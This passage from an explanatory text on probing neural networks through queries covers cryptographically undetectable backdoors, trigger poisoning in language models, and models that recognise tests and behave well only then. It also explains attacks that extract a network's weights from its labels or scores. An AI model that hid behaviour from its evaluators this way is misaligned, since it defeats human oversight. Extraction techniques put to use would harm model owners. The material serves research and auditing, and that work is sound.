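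In the simplest version, the company divides the input values into n groups and chooses a secret list of n bits. The network computes whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If the resulting pattern matches the secret list, the network gives the planted answer. Otherwise, it answers as usual. A query matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a failed query rules out only one pattern. With 128 groups, a billion billion queries would find a match with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. But the company can turn any application into a match by changing the sign of at most one value per group, so every ordinary input is close to one that triggers the planted answer.

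Someone who reads the weights could find the secret list, and someone who collects enough planted inputs could work it out. The main construction prevents this with a digital signature. A secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid new signature without the secret key. The network checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the network gives the answer that the company has encoded in the input. If not, it gives the original network's answer.

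Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure. No efficient algorithm that only sends queries can distinguish the altered network from the original, except with negligible probability. The proof has three main conditions:

- Secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that there are, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.
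- The investigator's computing time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the key. An exhaustive search would eventually succeed.
- The input is long enough to hold a signature. In a photograph or a loan application, the signature can sit in the least significant digits.

The theorem covers only investigators who are limited to queries. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of network with random first-layer weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove under stronger assumptions that even the weights don't reveal a backdoor. In those constructions, however, anyone who sees one planted input can activate the backdoor on other inputs. It is an open question whether a backdoor in a naturally trained network can be both undetectable from the weights and impossible to copy from a planted input.

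The bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the planted change, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

The rule of three still holds for ordinary customers, because they don't send valid signatures. After 3,000 clean queries from them, the bank can put the failure rate among them below 0.1%, but it can't conclude anything about people who have bought a signature. The theorem also gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates regions like this by accident.

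Kaneko shows that an attacker can't get the same protection by only adding labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and reconstruct the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a trigger that depended on one secret position could be installed and recovered, while one based on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither installed nor recovered. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit by changing the network or its random numbers directly.

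The defender in Kaneko's work has the model's weights and a supply of known triggers. An investigator with only black-box access usually has neither, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can hide behaviour without cryptography if it can distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones, as the disguised classifiers of Slack and colleagues did. A language model could respond to signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario.

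The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. If recognition is unrelated to how risky a prompt is, only the remaining prompts are informative, and the limit becomes

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

With 3,000 clean queries and r = 0.9, the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, there is no limit. The investigator can't work out r from clean results, because a safe model and a model that always recognises tests give the same results.

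The best way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test queries indistinguishable from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, and tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. They propose this to keep the distributions of test and deployment queries similar, but it also removes many of the cues that could reveal a test. It works less well for dangerous requests that rarely occur in ordinary use, because someone has to invent them.

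### Models that change after the test

A company can replace the model behind an interface at any time, which makes the old map out of date. Retraining from scratch gives a rough idea of how many decisions could change. Somepalli and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks from different random weights. The networks agreed on 96.0% of ordinary test pictures, but on only 84.0% after random crops, rotations, blurring and similar changes. For vision transformers, the figures were 86.9% and 78.4%. An update that starts from the existing weights would presumably change fewer decisions. Smaller changes to a model can also affect its decisions. When Zhao and colleagues stored Llama2-7B's weights with fewer bits, its answers near the decision boundary changed.

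An investigator can check whether a model has changed by sending it the same inputs again later. If the new version labels 1% of inputs differently, 300 random inputs will reveal a difference with 95% probability. Pairs of inputs just either side of the old decision boundary are more sensitive, because a small shift in the boundary changes one of their labels. If the model's replies are random, each input has to be sent many times. With 100 replies before and 100 after, the probability of a particular reply, if it starts near one half, has to move by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of these checks would detect a backdoor planted in an update.

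### Query budgets

The budgets below are for very different products, so the table can't rank the methods. Most buy information about one picture, one slice or one template:

| Method | Access | Queries | What they bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Labels | 20 | One crossing, to within a millionth of the line |
| Rule of three | Labels | 3,000 without a failure | A failure rate below 0.1% for one distribution, with 95% confidence |
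| HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues) | Labels | 20,000 per picture | An altered ImageNet picture at a median distance of 0.84 |
| Subspace sampling (Paiton and colleagues) | Labels, plus the network's loss to choose the subspace | About 2,000 per subspace, at 20 per bisection | Distances to the boundary in 100 directions |
| Planar slices (Somepalli and colleagues) | Labels | 1.25 million per network | Labels on 500 slices, for comparison with another network |
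| Classification images (Borji and Lin) | Labels | 1 million | Averages that classified 25.8% of digits correctly |
| Complete grids (Mayne and colleagues) | Labels | 1,600 to 1,936 | All combinations of two to four features in one template |
| Total Sobol indices (Fel and colleagues) | Scores | 3,936 per picture | The importance of 121 regions |
| Mimicry (Weißl and colleagues) | Scores | Up to 15,000 per search | One picture near the boundary |
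| BayesWarp (Duan and colleagues) | Scores and gradients | 10,000 changes per picture | At least one new label for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet picture |
| Tail forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Scores | 100 to 1,000 prompts | The risk of the worst of up to 90,000 prompts, within a factor of ten 72% of the time |

Queries add up quickly when a method works on one picture at a time. Computing total Sobol indices for 10,000 pictures would take 39 million queries, or about 18 hours at the speed that Fel and colleagues report. That is practical for someone who runs the network on their own computer, but perhaps not for someone who pays for each query.

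The number of queries needed also depends on access. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that use queries to search for label changes. Among the attacks with access to the model's scores, those that also used a surrogate model needed fewer queries.

The number of queries needed also varies between inputs and between networks. Zheng and colleagues found that pictures far from the boundary took more queries to attack, and that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted these attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. If an investigator sets the same query limit for every picture and reports only the successful searches, pictures far from the boundary will tend to be left out, and the boundary will seem closer than it is.

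## Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

An investigator who knows that a model is a ReLU network can sometimes work out its weights by querying it. The weights determine the output for every input, so recovering all of them exactly would also give the outputs for inputs that nobody has queried. The method relies on detecting changes in the output's slope at the inputs where hidden units switch on or off.

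### Kinks in the score

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias for each unit, and applies ReLU. For any particular input, ReLU multiplies a unit's value by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers, which is why it is linear inside each cell. In a network with three weight matrices, the slope of the output is

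W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of 1s and 0s that record which units are on. When the input crosses an activation boundary, one of these entries changes, and the slope usually jumps.

With score access, an investigator can measure the jump in slope. Where x1 is positive and x2 is negative, network A's score is x1 − 1, which has slope (1, 0). Where both are positive, the slope is (1, 1). The difference, (0, 1), is the second unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight of 1. The kink is at x2 = 0, so the unit's bias is 0.

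Queries can't separate the two factors in that product. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so replacing ReLU(x2) with ½ ReLU(2x2) leaves every output unchanged. Reordering the units also has no effect on the outputs. "Recovering the weights" therefore means recovering them up to reordering and rescaling of the units.

### What the activation boundaries determine

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the activation boundaries often determine everything else about the hidden layers. A first-layer unit receives a linear function of the network's input, so its activation boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. A deeper unit's boundary can bend, and their first theorem states that it does so exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. So if one boundary bends where two cross, its unit is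 in the deeper layer, and if neither bends, the units are in the same layer. The bends therefore show how many layers the network has and how many units are in each.

The second theorem states that the activation boundaries also determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. It has four conditions:

- The network is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and all its hidden units use ReLU.
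- Crossing any activation boundary changes the linear function that the network computes. This can fail if a whole layer is off for some inputs, because earlier units can then switch without affecting the output.
- The activation boundaries of any two connected hidden units cross somewhere.
- The network isn't one of a set of exceptions that has measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one.

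To see how a bend reveals a weight, suppose that network A's score goes into another ReLU unit instead of being the final output. The new unit switches where the score is zero, so its activation boundary has the same shape as network A's decision boundary. At (1, 0), its normal changes from the direction (1, 1) to the direction (1, 0). The investigator can measure these directions but not their lengths, so we write them with length 1, as (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0). If the investigator already knows that the first-layer unit switching there has the direction (0, 1), the two normals must differ by a multiple of it once they have the right lengths:

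(0.71, 0.71) − c × (1, 0) = w × (0, 1)

The only solution is c = 0.71 and w = 0.71, where w is the weight between the two units. The same calculation at (0, 1) gives a weight of 0.71 for the other first-layer unit. The new unit therefore correctly gives both first-layer units equal weight, and the factor of 0.71 is only a rescaling.

Some weights cannot be determined exactly by any set of queries. If a deeper unit is on only when a certain earlier unit is off, a slight change to the weight between them has no effect on any output.

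### Rolnick and Körding's algorithm

A third theorem shows that an algorithm can find the boundaries and the weights from queries, under the same conditions. The algorithm needs score access but no prior knowledge of the number of layers or units. It recovers the first layer as follows:

- Choose long line segments far from the origin, where activation boundaries are less crowded, and find the kinks in the score along each one.
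- Around each kink, find more kinks on short segments nearby, and fit a flat surface through them.
- Test points on that surface far from the original kink. If the score has a kink at all of them, the whole surface is an activation boundary and belongs to a first-layer unit.
- Read the unit's weights and bias from the equation of the surface.

The algorithm finds a kink by comparing slopes. Take the line x2 = −1 in network A, from x1 = −1 to x1 = 3. The scores at the start, middle and end are −1, 0 and 2. The average slope is 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, so there is a kink. The algorithm adds a point on each side of the middle, at x1 = 1/3 and x1 = 5/3. The slopes between neighbouring points, from left to right, are now 0.25, 1, 1 and 1. The kink must be to the left of x1 = 1, so the search drops the points at 1 and 5/3 and continues.

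For the next layer, the algorithm starts from the kinks that didn't belong to any first-layer unit. From each kink, it follows the unit's boundary across the nearest known activation boundary and measures the bend there. If the boundary it is following bends before reaching a known one, an unidentified unit must have caused the bend, and the algorithm leaves the boundary it was following for a later layer. The algorithm also uses the bends to determine which side of each earlier boundary is the "on" side, because only one choice of sides is consistent with all of them.

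Rolnick and Körding tried this on untrained networks and on networks trained to classify handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two, three and four layers. The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of units in that layer. They recovered second layers only in two-layer networks with ten units in the first layer, and sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. The theorems cover any depth, but these experiments don't show whether errors would build up in a deeper network.

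### Working from labels alone

An investigator with label access can't see kinks in the score, only bends in the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues find these bends in four steps:

- Find a point on the decision boundary by bisection.
- Take a random step away from it and bisect again to find a second boundary point.
- Extend the line through the two points. It stays on the boundary while the boundary is flat and leaves it at the next bend.
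- Measure the boundary's normal on each side of the bend.

They measure a normal to the boundary one coordinate at a time. After a small step along one input, they use bisection along another input to find the boundary again, and the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of two entries in the normal. This is far more precise than averaging random steps, as HopSkipJump does, but a picture with 3,072 values needs about 3,071 bisections per normal. If each bisection took 50 queries, measuring the two normals at one bend would take about 307,000 queries.

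One bend isn't enough to identify a unit, because labels give only the directions of the normals, not their lengths. On network A, the normals at (1, 0) point along (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the difference between these vectors is (0, 1), the second unit's input weights. If the true lengths were different, the difference would be a × (1, 1) − b × (1, 0) = (a − b, a), which could point in almost any direction. In the earlier calculation, we could solve for the lengths because we knew the first-layer unit's direction, which is unknown here.

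More precise measurements wouldn't help. The formula

x1 + x2 − 1 + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) + ReLU(−x1)

gives the same label as network A for every input, but one of its units switches along the line x1 − x2 = 1 instead of x2 = 0. Both lines pass through (1, 0), the only point where labels reveal that something switches.

More inputs make the problem easier. Suppose we add a third input and a third hidden unit to network A, so that the score is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x3) − 1. The second unit now causes bends in several places:

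| Where the second unit switches | Normals on the two sides | Possible directions for the unit's weights |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x3 negative | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | Any with a third entry of 0 |
| x3 = 1, x1 negative | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | Any with a first entry of 0 |

The only direction that fits both rows is (0, 1, 0), which is correct. In general, each bend confines the unit's weights to a plane, and two bends caused by the same first-layer unit confine them to the line where the planes meet. In thousands of dimensions, two such planes almost never share a direction by chance, so a shared direction is also good evidence that the same unit caused both bends. The attacker can use this to sort the bends by unit.

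After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input, treat that output as the input to the second layer, and repeat the process. Deeper layers require more bends because many units in the previous layer are off at any given input, and a single bend gives no information about the weights attached to those units.

### Which side is on

The direction (0, 1) doesn't show whether a unit computes ReLU(x2) or ReLU(−x2). The best earlier label-only attack tried every combination of signs in a layer. For a layer of 256 units, that would be 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

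Carlini and colleagues replaced this search with a statistical test. From a bend, they follow the decision boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the target unit is active, its changing output adds to the changes in later layers, so the next bend tends to come sooner. The difference is small because later units change only about 1.2 times as fast on that side on average, so the attacker repeats the comparison at many bends and takes a majority vote. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, reaching 99% confidence takes about 1,000 comparisons.

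### A network with 935,370 parameters

Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 weights and biases. The best earlier label-only attack had worked on networks with at most four hidden units. Their attack recovered the direction of each unit's weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, and every sign correctly. Recovering the directions took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a graphics processor, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours.

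The paper describes this as extracting all the parameters, but no single run went from labels to a finished network. Several parts of the experiment used information that an attacker wouldn't have:

- When recovering a layer, they assumed that all earlier layers were already perfectly known.
- They calculated the decision boundary's normals from the network's own weights instead of measuring them with bisection.
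- They left the sorting of bends by unit out of the running time. They checked afterwards that the sorting worked, but estimated that a simple version would take weeks.
- They supplied the bends and normals for the sign test in advance.

Measuring the normals from labels would add many queries to the attack. The first layer needed only a few thousand bends, but later layers could need millions. At 307,000 queries per bend, a million bends would take about 300 billion queries. The attack is polynomial in the network's size, as the paper's title states, but it can still be impractical.

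The total number of parameters also obscures how much they differ in difficulty, since 786,688 of them, or 84%, are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The experiment gives good evidence that each step works when the previous steps have gone perfectly, but much less evidence about what happens when small errors in one layer carry over to the next.

### Units that almost never switch

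The attack can find a unit only if the attacker finds inputs on both sides of its activation boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that finding such inputs becomes unrealistic in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per layer on pictures of digits and clothing, and measured how often each unit was on for random Gaussian inputs. For the units in each layer that were closest to always on or always off, the probability of seeing the rarer state fell roughly exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a unit was proportional to how often the unit switched.

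Leaving a dead unit (one that is always off) out of the copy does no harm as long as it stays off. But a persistent unit, which is always on, contributes to every output. When Ito and colleagues left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer, their estimates of weights in the tenth layer were wrong. Collecting more bends helped at first, but the error then levelled off. Wider networks had smaller errors, but an attacker can't choose the width.

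This is a strong objection to the claim that the attack always takes polynomial time. It doesn't prove that every label-only attack needs exponentially many queries, because the experiments measured how often units switch on random inputs. A search aimed at one unit might need far fewer queries. But if a unit never switches on any input, no search can find its activation boundary.

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x1 + 100) and x1 is always between 0 and 1. The ReLU has no effect, so the next layer always receives x1 + 100, a linear function of x1. The attacker can therefore treat the persistent unit as part of the next layer and estimate its contribution from bends that the next layer's units cause.

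If a layer has one persistent unit, the method reveals the direction of its weights. If it has several, each unit in the next layer reveals only a mixture of their weights. With enough mixtures, the attacker can build replacement units with the same combined effect, but can't recover the original units individually. In tests on digit classifiers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent units in one layer, the method found the right number of units and recovered the space spanned by their weights almost exactly. These tests assumed the attacker could locate bends without error.

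The copy is correct only while persistent units stay on and dead units stay off. If there are k such units and each breaks this rule on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy is right on at least a share 1 − kε of them. With 100 units and an ε of one in a billion, the copy is wrong on at most one input in ten million. But this guarantee applies only to the attacker's random inputs. If someone had planted a unit that switches on only in response to a secret trigger, the attack would classify it as dead and leave it out, so the copy would behave normally even when given the trigger.

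### Going from labels to a finished copy

The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), ran the whole attack on trained deep ReLU networks using only labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, they describe this as the first such demonstration. An updated version of the work by Carlini and colleagues also includes an end-to-end attack, but on a network whose weights were specially constructed rather than learned from data.

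The new attack finds signs without walking along the boundary. At the point (1, 0) in network A, the normal points along (1, 1) where the second unit is on and along (1, 0) where it is off. The cosine of the angle between the normal and the unit's direction, (0, 1), is 0.71 on the "on" side and 0 on the "off" side, because only the "on" normal includes the unit's weights. In a larger network, other units' weights overlap with the target's, so neither cosine is reliably zero, but over many bends the cosines should vary more on the "on" side. The attacker already has the normals from earlier steps, so this test usually needs no new queries.

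The simple version works badly in deeper layers and trained networks, because earlier layers distort the directions and many units have similar weights. Ito and colleagues correct for both effects. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, they tested 510 units in layers two to five, using 50 bends for each. Their method got 506 signs right, and the boundary-walking method got 337. The boundary-walking method was designed to use 100 to 1,000 bends, so 50 put it at a disadvantage. Both methods started with the exact bends and the exact weights of the earlier layers.

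When the attack looks for the directions of the weights in deeper layers, it can attribute a group of bends to one unit when they actually come from a later layer or all lie on one flat piece of the decision boundary. To reject some of these false units, the attack looks for a new place where the supposed activation boundary should meet the decision boundary, and checks for a bend there. To detect groups that lie on a flat piece, it checks whether the supposed unit's direction matches the normals already measured. If some of a real unit's weights are missing, the attack searches for bends where the relevant earlier units are on. If it finds none, it uses cross-layer extraction.

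The targets were digit and clothing classifiers with 16 units per layer and four or six hidden layers. The attack used 400,000 bends for each six-layer network. It recovered all units except dead and almost dead ones. Every copy gave the same label as its original on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs.

These networks are small. One with 784 inputs, six such layers and ten outputs has 14,090 weights and biases, less than a sixtieth of the number in the CIFAR-10 network. But recovering them is much better evidence that the attack works in practice, because each layer had to be recovered using the imperfect results from the layers before it.

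The 98% figure doesn't measure how well the copies classify real pictures. In a standard Gaussian distribution, half the values are negative and about 16% are above 1, so if valid pixels run from 0 to 1, practically none of the 100,000 inputs was a valid picture. Agreement on noise can also be easy. Borji and Lin's digit classifier labelled most white noise "8", and a copy that always answered "8" would have matched it most of the time. The recovery of nearly all the individual units is therefore more convincing than the agreement rate. Random noise also rarely switches on the almost dead units that the attack left out, so high agreement on noise is weak evidence that the copies match the original networks on inputs that do switch them on.

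Labels alone don't determine a network's scores. Multiplying all of its logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged. A copy made from labels could therefore match the original on every decision while being much more or less confident.

### Unknown and different architectures

Carlini and colleagues and both later papers assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many units are in each. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm finds these numbers, but it requires the network's scores.

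Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, are harder to recover. Rolnick and Körding explain that their method could still find the weights, but it would treat each position as a separate unit, so there would be very many units even for a picture of reasonable size. Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, often by keeping only the largest. The method doesn't apply to these networks because pooling adds kinks that don't come from any ReLU unit.

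Rolnick and Körding expect their approach to work on residual networks, where some connections skip layers, with small changes that they outline but don't test. A bend in such a network would reflect several paths between two units, so the attacker would have to work backwards from the nearest layer to separate those paths.

### The last layer of a language model

Language models built on the transformer design include operations that aren't piecewise linear, such as the softmax that sets how much attention each token pays to the others. The methods above therefore can't recover a whole model of this kind. The last step, however, is usually linear. The model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

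logits = W × h

The vocabulary usually has far more tokens than h has numbers. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and d is 4,000. Every prompt then produces 100,000 logits, but each list of logits is a mixture of the same 4,000 columns of W. If an investigator collects the complete logits for 5,000 prompts, at most 4,000 of the lists will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of them. If the prompts are varied enough, the number of independent lists equals d, the width of the model's last hidden layer. Rounded outputs make the count inexact, but the components should still drop sharply in size after the 4,000th.

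The same lists also reveal W up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible d-by-d matrix M, W × M and M⁻¹ × h give the same logits as W and h, so outputs alone can't distinguish them. Complete log-probabilities work almost as well, because they determine every difference between logits. An interface that returns only the top few tokens doesn't provide the complete lists this calculation needs.

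This reveals part of the last layer but nothing directly about how the earlier layers compute h. Those earlier layers do most of the computation that determines the model's decisions.

### Conditions that real services don't meet

The label-only attacks also depend on conditions that a public interface may not offer:

- **Unrestricted inputs.** The attacker can send any list of real numbers. In the sign tests on the CIFAR-10 network, the starting points had values between −5 and 5, although the training pictures used values from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would reject such inputs, and it would also round each colour value to one of 256 levels, which limits how precisely bisection can locate the boundary.
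- **High numerical precision.** Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors grow as the attack moves through the layers, because each layer's estimates depend on the previous ones.
- **Repeatable outputs.** Adding noise to the output defeats Rolnick and Körding's method, as they point out. It would also disrupt bisection in the label-only attacks.
- **Plain ReLU layers.** The attacks assume a fully connected network, while most modern image classifiers and language models have other kinds of layers.

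A developer or auditor with direct access to the weights doesn't need these attacks. A successful attack gives an outsider roughly the same access, which they could use to calculate the exact decision boundary on a slice, find an upper limit on how fast the score changes, or switch off individual units and observe the effect.

The weights still have to be interpreted. Network A has so few that anyone can see what it does, but the CIFAR-10 network has 935,370. Knowing each of them to 18 bits doesn't explain why the network labels a particular picture "frog" or which visual features its units respond to. Researchers who have the weights from the start face the same problem.

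## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

A network's mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Two networks with different mechanisms can give the same output for every input, in which case no set of queries can tell them apart. Network A is small enough to show how this happens.

### Networks B and C

Network A's score is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1. Two other networks behave much like it:

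- Network B has the score max(x1, x2, x1 + x2) − 1.
- Network C has the score max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2) − 1.

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Label from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (2, −3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −1 | no |

Networks A and B have different scores only when both inputs are negative. Both output "no" there, so an investigator with label access can never tell them apart. An investigator with score access can do so with a single query such as (−1, −2), but not if every query has both inputs between 0 and 1.

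Network C, the program mentioned at the end of the first section, matches network A's score everywhere because the largest of 0, x1, x2 and x1 + x2 is always the sum of the positive inputs. This may look like another way of writing the same formula, but we can build it as a different network with three hidden units:

u = ReLU(x1 + x2)
v = ReLU(x2 − x1)
w = ReLU(x1 + v − u)
score = u + w − 1

Each of network A's units depends on one input. In network C, u depends on the sum of the inputs, v depends on their difference, and w is active only when one input is positive and the other is negative. The sum x1 + v is the larger of the two inputs, and u + w is the larger of u and x1 + v. At (2, −1), network A's units have the values 2 and 0, while network C's units u, v and w have the values 1, 0 and 1. Both networks give a score of 1.

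This is consistent with Rolnick and Körding's theorem, which says that queries can determine a network's weights. The theorem requires that crossing any activation boundary changes the linear function the network computes, and network C doesn't meet this condition. Unit v switches where x1 = x2, but w is off there, so the score has no kink. Unit u switches where x1 + x2 = 0, but w falls as fast as u rises, so the score has no kink there either. The score has kinks only on the two axes, so an investigator who applied the algorithm to network C would recover network A.

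The cancellation between u and w requires exact weight values, so it would rarely occur in a trained network. The missing kink at x1 = x2 is less unusual, because it would remain after small changes to the weights. An investigator who relies on the theorem has to know beforehand that the network meets its conditions, and queries can't establish that.

### Moore's machines and Block's table

The mathematician Edward Moore studied the general problem in 1956, using sealed machines with a finite number of internal states. The finite automaton described earlier needs only two states to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A machine with four states can produce the same reports by counting the 1s up to four, starting again, and reporting "odd" at one and three. No sequence of symbols distinguishes these two machines. Moore also proved that after any finite experiment, there are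 other machines that would have produced the same record but would behave differently in a further experiment.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) applies this kind of argument to intelligence. It disputes the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything a person types. Block imagined programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

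Such a machine would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever anyone typed. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't think the process has to resemble ours, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently.

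A list of stored replies and a process that works out each reply can produce the same conversations, so a record of those conversations doesn't show which one produced them. This is true whether or not Block's verdict on the machine is right.

### What narrows the possibilities

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the machine stored only one reply to each remark, the number would depend only on the other person's 50 sentences, but it would still be 10⁷⁵⁰. By comparison, a language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

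Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is fair for his purpose, but an investigator with a real network can ignore mechanisms that wouldn't fit inside it. Suppose a model of that size correctly answers 3,000 randomly chosen sums of two ten-digit numbers. By the rule of three, it is probably right on more than 99.9% of such sums. There are about 10²⁰ of them, far too many to store separately, so the model must use some procedure that works for many sums at once, though the queries don't show which one. A limit on size might not exclude the hybrid machine Block also describes, which combines a smaller set of stored conversations with some simple tricks.

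This argument uses the model's size, which isn't part of the record of queries. Block makes a similar point about people who would redefine intelligence to exclude machines whose searches grow exponentially. He says they concede his case, because their new definition refers to internal processing.

Errors in the outputs can narrow down the possible mechanisms. A program that adds digit by digit and sometimes fails to carry will make most of its mistakes on sums with many carries. A damaged table of answers would have mistakes scattered among easy and hard sums. But without errors, the outputs don't distinguish the two, and a table could contain the same mistakes the program would make.

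Response times are harder to interpret because a standard feedforward network does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, whichever procedure its weights carry out. So its timing may not show whether it adds digit by digit, which takes more steps for longer numbers, or looks up stored answers, which takes one search each. Timing is more informative for a language model that writes out its reasoning, since harder problems may need more text. Delays on a public service can also come from the provider's computers.

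Success on new combinations is evidence against pure memorisation. If a network was trained on only some of the possible sums and gets the others right, it can't simply be repeating answers from its training data. An outsider who doesn't know which sums were in the training data can't use this argument if the network is large enough to store every sum and its answer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

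Different mechanisms for the same behaviour also occur in real networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, x and y, and its distance d from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a map of the network's behaviour.

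One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew those pictures to make the next set. After many generations, one network drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to match the colour of each pixel in the skull picture, and the
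 two skulls look the same.

Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so its behaviour can be shown as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetrical in early layers and mostly stay that way, and some units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the SGD network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the SGD network, changing any of the weights they varied distorted the skull without producing a meaningful change of this kind. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but also released the full set. Changing the weights in random directions gave a similar contrast, so the result doesn't seem to depend on varying weights individually.

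Some query might still separate the networks. Kumar and colleagues write that the SGD network produces precisely the same image, while *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) calls the output of an SGD network trained on a Picbreeder butterfly "nearly identical". The picture also covers only a grid of positions, where d is always the true distance from the centre. Someone with black-box access could send positions between the pixels or outside the frame, or combine x and y with the wrong d. Nothing in the training made the networks agree on those inputs. The experiment is good evidence that agreement over a whole map can leave the mechanism undetermined, but it doesn't show that trained networks can be completely functionally equivalent, as networks A and C are.

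*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies further training in pairs of networks that behave the same but differ internally. It argues that networks organised like those from Picbreeder are less prone to forgetting what they had learned. Two models with the same map might therefore have different maps after the same update.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have disorganised mechanisms too. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They conclude that the model used different algorithms for adding in different contexts. The answers show that something about the objects affected the result. But a single adding procedure could also fail if the animal words distorted the numbers before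 the model added them. Testing the two explanations would require measurements inside the model.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found different mechanisms in networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks worked with 59 numbers instead of 12. They describe two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle:

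- The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, or 30 after a full turn. That is the position of 1.
- The pizza algorithm finds the point midway between the two numbers. For every pair with the same sum, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer.

To see whether outputs can separate them, write p for the number of positions, a and b for the numbers to add, and c for a possible answer. With w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle, the logits are

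clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It multiplies every possible answer's logit by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer is largest unless it is zero. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer gets these logits:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
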